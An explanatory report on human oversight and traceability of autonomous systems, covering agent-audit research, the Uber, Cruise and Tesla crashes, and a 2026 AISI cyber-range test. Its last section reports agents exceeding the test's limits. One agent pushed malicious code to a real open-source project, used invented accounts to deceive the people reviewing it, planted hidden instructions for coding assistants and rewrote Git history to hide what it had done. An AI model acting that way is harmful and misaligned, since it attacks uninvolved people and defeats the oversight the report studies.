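# Human oversight of autonomous systems and the loss of traceability: when accountability can no longer be reconstructed

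## Oversight, accountability and the records that connect them

An autonomous system chooses and carries out actions without a person deciding each one. Examples include self-driving cars, automated trading programs and AI agents. AI agents use a language model to choose their next step and software tools to act, for example by searching databases, running code or sending messages. Human oversight is the set of arrangements by which people approve, watch, stop or review what an autonomous system does. When the system still causes harm, people want someone to explain what happened and bear the consequences. Whether anyone has to do so depends a good deal on which records survive.

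Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, describe an ordinary office task that goes wrong. A company's AI agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and tries to send it on behalf of an employee. A policy check (software that compares each action with the company's rules) blocks the email. The agent changes the content and tries again, and a human approves. The next day the recipient reports that the email contains information the company should not have disclosed.

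The information got out even though the company had a rule check and a human approver. Did the approver know about the first attempt? Did the second draft remove the problem, or only reword it so that the check no longer caught it? According to Nian and colleagues, nobody can answer such questions with confidence for most agent systems now in use.

### Before, during and after

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) is the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines oversight as active monitoring by at least one human operator who evaluates the system's decisions and can intervene. The document concentrates on oversight while the system runs, because a person can then still stop an output before it takes effect. For AI agents, it makes sense to count approval beforehand and review afterwards as oversight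 too, because each requires something different from the person doing it.

When each action needs approval, a person reviews what the agent proposes before the agent does it. The approver of the email needs more than the text of the draft. They need to know where each piece of information came from, who will receive it, and that the check had already blocked an earlier version and why. Someone who sees only a well-formed email will probably approve it. A 2023 experiment in the journal *Radiology*, cited by the EDPS, offers some evidence for this concern. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside an AI system's suggested classifications. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their experience, even though they could see the raw images. An agent that waits for approval at every step also saves the approver little work.

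Supervision with the power to stop lets the agent run while someone watches. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents to list what a supervisor needs: adequate knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, a sufficient view of its actions, meaningful control over it, and the chance to intervene in time. Timely intervention depends on the other three, since a pause button is no use to someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it. Supervisors also need the authority to act on what they see. In 2020 Ofqual, the exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but as the EDPS recounts, the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the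 algorithm.

People who review a run afterwards have to rely on the records it left. For an AI agent, the main record is the transcript, which stores its instructions, outputs, tool calls and their results. Transcripts get long quickly. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to work out which two of the US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east.

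Checking only an agent's answer can miss a flawed method. In a biology laboratory, an agent had to compare the walking speed of a group of fruit flies with a light on and with it off, and its figures fell within the tolerance the researchers had set. The researchers discovered only by going through its steps that it had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly's speeds happened to be close to the average. Asking the agent to explain itself afterwards is a poor substitute for going through the steps, because a model's account of its own reasoning can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

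People can also set limits before the agent starts, such as which files it can open or which actions need permission. Passi and Singh call this steering. It requires people to anticipate what might go wrong. If the company had given its agent access only to the customer details needed for the email, it would have depended much less on the alertness of one approver. In a later checklist, the EDPS (2026) asks for oversight in proportion to the risk, and for that oversight to be clearly defined and properly documented in every case.

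### When a second company is involved

Now suppose the outside service belongs to a second company, which uses its own AI agent to handle requests. The first agent sends a request about a customer's delivery. The second agent picks a tool, looks up the order, and returns the delivery date along with the customer's home address. The first agent puts both into the email.

This is a cross-domain action, meaning a sequence of actions that passes through systems run by different organisations or governed by different rules. Oversight may work as designed at each company and still miss the problem. The approver at the first company cannot see the second company's agent and has no authority to stop it. Staff at the second company see a routine request from a client but never see the email.

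The delegation chain, the sequence of people, agents and tools through which authority for the action passed, now runs from an employee to an agent, across a company boundary to another agent, and on to that agent's tools. The first company's log may end with a reply from outside, while the second company's log begins with a request from outside. Nian and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a log records one agent's call to an external service but not that a different agent had started the task. An auditor can see who carried out the last step but cannot trace the task any further back. Text also loses its history as people and programs copy it into emails, reports and ticketing systems. Nian and colleagues treat all this as normal for agents in use, and they list as an unsolved research problem how several parties, each holding part of the record, could reach a joint verdict.

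### What the terms mean

Accountability exists when someone has to explain an action and bear its consequences. Traceability means being able to follow an outcome back to the actions, inputs and people that produced it. *Outlining Traceability* (2021) sets a fairly high standard, requiring an account of how and for what purpose a system was built, as well as how it worked. For the email, that account would include who gave the agent access to customer records and why.

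A system is auditable if it produces and keeps enough trustworthy evidence for an outsider to judge its conduct. Auditing is the outsider's work, and most of it is reconstruction, which means establishing after the event what happened, in what order, why and on whose authority.

The evidence can include audit trails and provenance records. An audit trail is a time-ordered record of events, kept so that someone can check them later. For the email, it would show that the agent read the records, queried the service, tried to send, was blocked, tried again, received approval and sent the email. A provenance record describes what the email was made of and who or what contributed to it, such as a line from a customer file, an address from the second company's reply and the approval of a particular employee. A company can easily have an audit trail without a provenance record. Nian and colleagues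 note that a trace typically records what each step did but not what it relied on, so the auditor has to infer the connections. For example, a trail that lists "read customer file" and then "sent email" does not show whether the disclosed address came from that file or from somewhere else.

Nian and colleagues claim that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This is close to true by definition, because they define accountability as an auditor's ability to determine whether the system complied with policy and to assign responsibility for violations. In the broader sense of accountability, explaining what happened requires auditability, but imposing consequences may not. A law can impose liability without proof of fault, and the company then pays whether or not anyone learns why the email went out.

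### Five questions for an auditor

A satisfactory audit of the email would have to establish five things, which Nian and colleagues write as a verdict *V* = (*s*, *c*, *ν*, *r*, *σ*). Here *s* is the action under examination, *c* the context in which it occurred, *ν* the finding that it complied with or violated a stated policy, *r* the responsible component or chain, and *σ* the guarantee that protects the record. A verdict missing any of these items is either incomplete or untrustworthy.

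To establish that the agent sent an email disclosing information it should have withheld, an auditor needs the email's full text, the recipient, and the data the agent had read. A log can list every action and still be too sparse to show what happened. If it records that the agent queried a database but includes neither the query nor the result, the auditor can't tell what the agent looked up.

*In what context?* The answer changes what the event means. If the log contains only the reading of the records and the sending of the email, the run shows no sign of a problem. If it also contains the block, the retry and the approval, the auditor can see that the second draft might be an honest correction or a way around the rule, and can compare the two drafts to find out. Gaps in the log can mislead the auditor, because a step that nobody recorded looks the same as a step that never happened. Nian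 and colleagues consider telling the two apart an open problem.

Whether the email was permitted depends on the rule. Software can check the rule "An email containing customer data needs human approval", and this email passes because a human approved it. If the log has no field for approvals, the result is neither a pass nor a violation. The rule is undecidable from that record, and adding more entries without the field will not change this. "Do not disclose information that could identify the customer" is harder to check because someone has to judge what the text reveals, and the framework of Nian and colleagues does not yet cover such rules. The email can therefore satisfy every rule that software can check and still be a wrongful disclosure.

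*Who was responsible?* The name in the log is that of the employee who approved, but blaming only that employee would probably be unfair. Passi and Singh use the term "moral crumple zones" for people in this position, who absorb the blame for failures that others shaped. A fuller answer includes people further back in the delegation chain, such as whoever gave the agent its access and whoever wrote a check that a reworded draft could pass. In the version with two companies, it also includes the firm whose agent returned a home address that nobody had asked for. A record can establish what each of them did, but deciding how much blame each deserves requires further judgement.

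*Can the evidence be trusted?* The story doesn't give enough information to tell. If the company keeps its log in a database that its own staff can edit, the recipient has to trust the company for the other four answers. Engineers can make a record tamper-evident, so that later changes can be detected even if nothing prevents them, but Nian and colleagues found this protection in only two of the approaches they surveyed.

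The five questions are a proposal that has not yet been tested as a whole. Nian and colleagues have tried out individual mechanisms, mostly with tools they built themselves, but have not yet completed a full audit of a working system and reached a verdict. They also leave open how complete a record has to be.

### Nobody to blame, or nobody to find

All of this assumes that there is a responsible party for the records to identify, which some philosophers doubt. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody deserves blame, however much anyone knows about what happened.

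The argument holds that people can fairly be held responsible only for what they control, which means they knew the relevant facts and were free to choose differently. This works well enough for ordinary machines. An operator who uses a machine as the manual describes is responsible for the results, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine departs from the manual. Responsibility is harder to assign when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, because its behaviour depends partly on its surroundings and neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict it. Its mistakes may not be defects either, since it learns by trial and error. Supervision cannot always restore control, because the machine may be faster than its supervisor or have better information. Requiring a human expert beside a machine that diagnoses lung cancer would also defeat its purpose if it was built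 for places that have no expert.

Matthias gives the example of an elevator system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting leads to a considerable financial loss. Suppose engineers recover the record of every trip and setting and can explain exactly why no elevator came. The manufacturer still could not have foreseen the failure, so on Matthias's argument it would be unjust to blame the manufacturer, and no one else is an obvious candidate for blame. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI agents, whose users, developers and deployers all lack complete control of what the agent does.

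The loss of traceability is a different problem, in which someone is responsible but nobody can establish who. Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, illustrate it with chewing gum on a pavement. Whoever dropped the gum is to blame, but the pedestrian who steps in it will never find out who that was. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized in March 1987 with the loss of nearly 200 lives, is a messier case of the same kind. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, somebody else had failed to check them, and the ship had design faults. Several people were responsible, and it was hard to work out how much responsibility each bore. Better records would help in both of these cases, but not in the case of the elevator.

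The main reply to Matthias is that those who choose to deploy a system are responsible for what it does. Lauwaert and Oimann compare the deployer to a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver had no control at the moment of the accident but is still responsible, having known the risk, weighed it and decided to drive. Similarly, a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon cannot predict which mistake it will make, but knows, or ought to know, that it may kill civilians. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he allows that the elevator's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without adequate warning. The reply also seems to apply directly to the company in the email case, because anyone who gives an agent both customer records and the means to send email can foresee that the wrong information may reach the wrong person.

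*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) frames the reply in terms of organisations, which decide whether to deploy a system, how much authority to grant it and what evidence to keep. People appear to judge responsibility in a similar way. In experiments reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants still held developers causally responsible even when they gave the AI the leading causal role. These experiments are evidence of how people assign blame, but they do not establish whether people are right to assign it that way.

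The reply has limits. Lauwaert and Oimann accept that a gap may remain where nobody could have foreseen the harm, and *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises the case of an AI system with no identifiable human owner, and so no deployer to turn to. The reply also depends heavily on evidence, because holding deployers to their choice requires showing who made it, what authority they gave the agent and what they knew at the time. With two companies there are two deployers, and *Agents of Chaos* (2026) observes that responsibility is hard to attribute cleanly once agents trigger one another's behaviour. If the logs lack detail, the first company can maintain that the home address came from outside, the second that its agent never sent one, and an auditor cannot decide between them.

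## Automated driving crashes: a human supervisor, and evidence held by the manufacturer

A car crash should be easier to reconstruct than the email, because only a few seconds matter and the vehicle has cameras and sensors pointed at nearly everything relevant. Detailed records did exist after the crashes in Tempe (2018), San Francisco (2023) and Key Largo (2019), but the manufacturers held most of them. Two of the cars also had a distracted person behind the wheel, who was the obvious person to blame.

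### Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's experimental self-driving system killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez, Uber's safety driver, sat behind the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the system failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, worked out what happened mainly from the system's own data. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

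| Seconds before impact | Uber's system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, at first with no predicted movement | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Switches to "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
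| 1.2 | Switches to "bicycle", fully in the car's path; too late to steer around; a one-second hold on braking begins | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Hold ends; system sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switches off because the driver has taken the wheel, at 39 mph | Starts to steer left |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors detected Herzberg when the car was still about 350 feet away. The main problem was that the software failed to predict where she was going. Whenever it changed an object's classification, it discarded the object's earlier positions, and without them it usually treated the object as stationary. It therefore registered Herzberg, who was walking steadily across the road, as a series of new objects, none of them heading into the car's lane. The software also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians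 crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's drivers told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians, and the company trained them for it.

Uber's engineers deliberately delayed hard braking because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g), the software waited one second. During that second it checked whether the danger was real, and the driver could take over, but the car did not sound an alert when the wait began. Afterwards, the car would brake as hard as its settings allowed only if this would avoid the collision. If braking could only soften the impact, the car sounded an alert and slowed gradually. In Tempe, the first warning to Vasquez came a fifth of a second before the car hit Herzberg.

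The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled both whenever its system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road with its own systems switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These simulations assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an obvious interest in the result, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, got similar results on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle.

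### Watching a machine that rarely fails

A camera facing the driver recorded Vasquez looking down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads that night. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road where the crash happened about 23 minutes later. Hulu's records showed that her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash.

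Research on automation has found the same lapse in air traffic control, aviation and industrial monitoring, which suggests that Uber had not simply hired the wrong person. People who supervise a machine that seldom fails gradually stop checking it, which researchers call automation complacency. The effect gets worse as the machine improves, because there are fewer failures to keep the supervisor alert. Uber's test cars had covered this route about 50,000 times. In the 39 minutes before the crash, Vasquez's car prompted her to take over once, for a few seconds.

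Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) describes how other people coped with the same job. In 2013 Google asked employees to try its self-driving cars on their commutes and told them to watch the road. They typed on their phones, curled their eyelashes and slept, and Google ended the trial within weeks. Adam Caplinger, an Uber driver in Pittsburgh, took a photo at a red light on his first day alone in the car and reported himself. When managers showed him the footage, he saw that he had kept typing after the car started moving, which he did not remember.

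Caplinger was alone because Uber had removed the second employee from its test cars in autumn 2017. Until then, one person watched the road while another noted problems on a laptop. Uber replaced the laptop with a tablet on the dashboard and gave both jobs to the driver, which let the company run more cars. Uber says cost played no part in the decision. The NTSB concluded that the change gave the remaining driver more to do and removed someone who might have spotted a hazard or reminded the driver to look up.

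Uber could have used the cameras to check whether its drivers were watching the road, but supervisors rarely looked at the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 drivers breaking the rule against using phones, retrained nine and dismissed nine. The number of checks they made is unknown, because Uber kept a record only when it found a violation. Vasquez had no recorded violations, but her supervisor told investigators that he had never reviewed any video of her. Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, had emailed executives and lawyers five days before the crash, urging them to put a second person back in every car.

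### One prosecution

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) traces the history of blaming the person nearest the machine through nuclear power and aviation. Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" to describe this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator takes the blame for a failure they had only limited control over, which protects the reputation of the technology.

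The way aircraft autopilots are certified can put the blame on the pilot even when no one is looking for a scapegoat. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. Research shows that people perform badly when they suddenly have to take control, but certification doesn't cover how the pilot and autopilot work together. So if the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed.

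Elish does not claim that this always happens. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses, and the blame fell on the manufacturer. The technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and investigators had spent months on the causes before the accidents became widely known. Vasquez was in a much worse position, because the crash was news around the world the next day, and within days the public could watch her looking down just before it.

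Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter ten days after the crash, and with other relatives later. The criminal case against the company ended a year after the crash. Polk (2019), the chief prosecutor of another Arizona county, reviewed the evidence because the local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber. She found "no basis for criminal liability" on the company's part but gave no reasons, so it is unclear from her letter whether she thought Uber's decisions were lawful or merely too hard to prosecute. In August 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez alone, for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

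The prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, told the judge that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", to watch the road. Her argument has considerable merit. Uber trained its drivers in emergency takeovers, banned phones and fired people who broke the ban. A poster in the garage showed a driver staring at a phone. The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. Even Flavio Beltran, whom Uber had fired for taking a photo while on duty, told Wired that what Vasquez did was far worse.

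Vasquez also fits Elish's definition imperfectly. The operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, one of Elish's main examples, made bad decisions because their instruments misinformed them about the cooling water. Vasquez could see the road and could have braked at any moment. It seems fair to blame her for not looking, but less fair that only she faced criminal charges, given that the NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes. Her lawyer argued that with no second person in the car, such a crash was only a matter of time.

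The NTSB's work could do little to change this. Its reconstruction of the crash was the fullest, but the agency investigates to prevent future crashes and does not assign blame. Federal law also forbids the use of its accident reports as evidence in civil suits for damages.

### What the cameras missed

The video from Tempe had weaknesses too. Soon after the crash, the city's police chief said it would have been hard for anyone to avoid Herzberg because she had come out of the shadows. In the dashboard footage, she becomes visible only about 2 seconds before impact. But investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found it much better lit than it looked in the video. In a police test, an officer driving slowly towards the site could see a colleague standing in for Herzberg from 637 feet away. Polk also thought the video probably misrepresented what happened, and asked for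 an expert to establish what the driver would have seen. The Tempe police eventually judged the crash "entirely avoidable".

The camera facing Vasquez recorded where she was looking but not what she was looking at, because the bottom of the console was out of its view. The NTSB concluded that she was looking at her personal phone. Her lawyers later said that the show was playing on that phone on the passenger seat, while she looked at a messaging program used by Uber's employees on a work phone on her knee. Hulu's records show that the episode was playing, but not whether she watched it. On either account she was not looking at the road, but if her lawyers were right, her work phone had distracted her.

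### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman who was crossing against a red light and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi had no safety driver to blame. According to prosecutors (Local News Matters, 2024), it ran over her and stopped, did not detect her underneath, then tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

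Another driver largely caused the first impact, but the taxi caused the dragging. Cruise had video of both. The law required it to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, and its report left out the dragging. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its conduct. In January 2024 the firm reported that Cruise's staff had tried to play the full video in meetings with regulators, but that poor internet connections had kept some officials from seeing it clearly. The staff had relied on the video to show the dragging and had not described it aloud, even when officials could not see the video properly.

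In November 2024, Cruise admitted providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. It agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file a charge and later drop it if the company keeps to the terms. Cruise also had to cooperate with further investigations and send prosecutors annual reports. Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution* reports that officials gave the company credit for its prompt internal investigation and its offer to cooperate.

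NHTSA had already fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024 for incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report*. The two fines totaled $2 million, and both were for what Cruise told the government rather than how its taxi drove. California's motor vehicle department hurt the business more by suspending the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. Liedtke (2024) wrote that the collision had derailed General Motors' ambitions for self-driving cars.

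The case is partly encouraging, since the omission came out and the company was penalized for it. But the regulator had been relying on Cruise for an accurate account of what Cruise's vehicle had done. Martha Boersch, who headed the criminal division of the federal prosecutor's office in San Francisco, said that companies that want to share the roads "must be fully truthful in their reports to their regulators" (Claims Journal, 2024). The rule is right, but it leaves open how a regulator would notice when a company breaks it.

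### Key Largo, April 2019

Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed but requires the driver to stay attentive. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was using it in his Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed Benavides Leon and severely injured Angulo.

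Benavides's family and Angulo needed data from the car's driving computer to show what Autopilot had done. According to an August 2025 report in *The Washington Post*, Tesla said it did not have the data, and the plaintiffs then hired a self-described hacker, who found it on a chip from the wrecked car. Tesla later acknowledged that its servers had held a copy all along, and one of its lawyers said the company had believed it did not have the data. If the chip had been destroyed, the plaintiffs would probably have gone to trial without the data.

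In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash and McGee responsible for the rest. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Tesla has to pay $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages. Trust in the company also came up several times during the trial. Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* reports that the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, called the name "Autopilot" misleading.

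McGee had been about as inattentive as Vasquez, but the outcome was quite different, partly because his case was civil and hers was criminal. A civil jury can divide responsibility by percentage, so the Miami jury could find McGee mostly to blame and still make Tesla pay. A criminal court has to decide whether each defendant is guilty, and in Arizona only one defendant ever appeared.

Tesla argues that the driver's negligence caused the crash and that its product had no defect, according to CBT News' *Tesla appeals $242.5M wrongful death verdict over Autopilot crash*. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom rejected the company's request to overturn the verdict. She wrote that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (Insurance Journal, 2026).

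The case then went to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. In July 2026 several business groups filed a brief supporting Tesla. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), they object to a duty to fit safety features that are not standard in the industry, and to the size of the punitive award. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. That limit would reduce the punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

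### What a car's recorders keep

Most modern cars have an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of data when the car detects a crash. US rules specify what the recorder must store in any car that has one, including speed, accelerator and brake use before the crash, the change in speed during it, and whether seat belts were fastened and airbags deployed. For years the rules required only five seconds of data from before the crash, but in December 2024 NHTSA decided to extend this to 20 seconds.

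These recorders suit collisions between ordinary cars. Their data can show that a driver braked late, but not what an automated system detected or why it acted as it did. Hitting a pedestrian may not slow a heavy vehicle enough to trigger them. In Tempe the SUV's speed fell only from 39 to 37 mph in the first 0.7 seconds after impact, and its airbags did not deploy. Volvo's factory-fitted modules kept between 8 and 15 seconds of data. The module that normally logged driver-assistance features had recorded nothing about them because Uber had switched those features off.

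The older recorders were not designed to show whether the person or the automated system was driving. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020 for systems that keep a car in its lane without constant supervision, requires a separate device for this, the data storage system for automated driving. The device records the date and time whenever the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. It also records why the system switched off, for example because the driver turned the wheel. The United States does not apply the regulation.

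Such a log is useful, but the Tempe crash shows how it could mislead. Vasquez took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, which switched off Uber's system, so she was formally in control of the car when it hit. The regulation allows the recorded time to be off by about a second, so the log might not establish whether she took over before or after the impact. It would also omit the changing classifications, the discarded positions and the one-second hold on braking, so an investigator who had only this log could easily blame her for the whole crash.

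A driver and an automated system can also share control. Tesla maintains that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed while the car was still steering itself. A log entry that records only whether Autopilot was on or off is therefore not enough to judge who was responsible for what. An investigator also needs to know who controlled the speed, who controlled the steering, and what the car had told the driver about both.

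### Who holds the record

Manufacturers do collect the richer data, because their engineers need it to improve the software. In Tempe the police had physical control of the evidence from the start. They towed the car to their facility, obtained warrants and took the memory card from the dashboard camera. An officer also warned Uber's staff that altering recordings would be a crime. But Uber's employees still had to download the driving system's data from the impounded car while police officers stood by. Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of the NTSB, told Wired that everyone needed Uber to share its findings because the software was proprietary.

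The NTSB checked the car's speed and movements against Volvo's modules, and the two sources matched. It had no comparable second source for how Uber's software had classified Herzberg. The data Uber provided was damaging to Uber, which is a reason to believe it. An NTSB investigator also praised the company's cooperation. But in a 48-minute call, a technical program manager told the lead detective not to count on Uber being completely forthcoming, and warned that Vasquez might take too much of the blame.

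Investigators could test Vasquez's account much more easily. She told them that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the tablet just before the crash. Hulu's records and the video undermined the first claim, and the tablet's data contradicted the second. Vasquez controlled none of these records. The tablet's data came from Uber, which had reasons to prefer an explanation centred on the driver. One party under investigation therefore supplied evidence against the other, although that does not make the data false.

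Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, but an order is of limited use when a company says the evidence does not exist and nobody else can check. Better sensors and longer recordings would not have fixed this problem. The plaintiffs in the Tesla case could check because they had the chip and someone able to read it. A car could send a sealed copy of its crash data to an independent body at the same time as it sends one to the manufacturer, in a format that outsiders can read. The manufacturer would then no longer be the only one to know what the recording contains, though it would still decide much of what the car records.

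## The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 test: agents that acted on other people's systems

After the crash in Tempe, investigators depended on Uber for the record of what its software had done. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, was in a better position in July 2026 because it ran the agents itself, on its own machines, and kept their transcripts. But some of those agents acted against people who had nothing to do with the test, and up to three days passed before anyone at the institute noticed.

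AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, simulated networks built for practising attacks. The institute ran seven models on them 122 times in total. In each run, an agent had to work alone over many steps to find a protected piece of data. The agents ran on virtual machines cut off from the institute's other systems, but AISI had removed two other safeguards. It gave the agents access to the open internet, because a human attacker would have it and because the agents needed to download tools. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous uses of a model. Both choices were common in tests of this kind, which try to find the most a model can do.

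AISI found that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 actions were part of a single sustained effort by one agent.

That agent first tried to solve the challenge by permitted means and failed, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). It then wrongly concluded that it could reach its target through a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* traces the error to the project developer's email address, which happened to use a web domain the agent had already come across in the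 test network. The agent submitted a change containing malicious code, then invented several people to press the maintainer, who runs the project, to accept it. It also sent malicious files directly to developers and planted hidden instructions for their AI coding tools. The maintainer refused the change. The effort lasted 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026).

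AISI found no real-world harm from the agents' actions, although it says a few had limited effects in contained circumstances. It also acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented the agent from succeeding.

### Who noticed, and when

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving one of the test machines through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Within minutes the team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity and soon found the malicious submission. They ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. The institute also suspended staff access to four models, including Mythos 5.

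The one-hour response was fast, but the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July and took much longer to detect because nobody was watching the runs as they happened. The alert came from general network monitoring and depended on the route the agent used. If the agent had sent the same messages over an ordinary connection, the activity might well have gone unnoticed for longer.

The institute also probably did not stop the worst run. XenoSpectrum reports that the agent continued until it reached its token limit, the cap on how much text a run may process. If so, the agent reached that limit before anyone intervened, and the staff's quick response stopped only whatever else was still running.

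Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, had noticed the attack without knowing what it was. After examining the submission, he warned the maintainer that it would install malware. The agent, posting under an invented name, replied that the suspicious code was accidentally left over from private testing. It altered the submission and kept asking the maintainer to accept it. The agent then joined the discussion from a second account, claimed to have reviewed the code independently, and recommended it.

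Demir did not realise he was arguing with an AI agent. According to SC Media, he began to doubt his conclusion after two apparent strangers disagreed with him. He ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help analyse it, and confirmed that he was right. The maintainer then closed the submission.

The maintainer and Demir could see the proposed code, two user names and an argument between them, but not the test, the instructions behind it or the agent's plans. After Demir's challenge, the agent edited the visible record of its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The Hacker News reports that it also rewrote the history kept by Git, the software that stores successive versions of a project's code. That history is an audit trail, which the agent under suspicion was able to edit.

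Tracing the attack from GitHub back to its source would therefore have been very hard, because the names were invented, the history had been altered and the traffic was routed through a network designed to hide its origin. Tracing it from AISI outwards was much easier, because the institute had the transcripts and could match them to the public page. The public knows who was behind the attack because AISI recognised its own agent and disclosed what had happened. It told GitHub and the other people affected, and worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind. If AISI had kept no transcripts or had stayed quiet, the maintainer might never have learned where the submission came from.

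Some details also remained unclear despite good transcripts. AISI wrote in August that no agent had tried to break out of its test environment or attack the institute's systems. In October Anthropic examined the eight other Mythos 5 runs with unsanctioned actions, and XenoSpectrum reports that in six of them the model had repeatedly tried to guess the evaluation computer's password. The two accounts may both be true, for example if that computer was the isolated machine the agent was already running on. But a reader of the August report alone would not have expected the October finding.

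### Why the agent did it

AISI said in August that the agent acted as it did because it was trying to complete its task. The task was hard, and the institute had accidentally made it harder in some runs by giving agents instructions for the wrong range, which put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. Mythos 5 received such instructions in 10 runs and tried to attack the forbidden route in seven, according to XenoSpectrum. The mistake can't fully explain the agents' behavior, because in some runs they went outside the test even though they had everything they needed to solve it properly.

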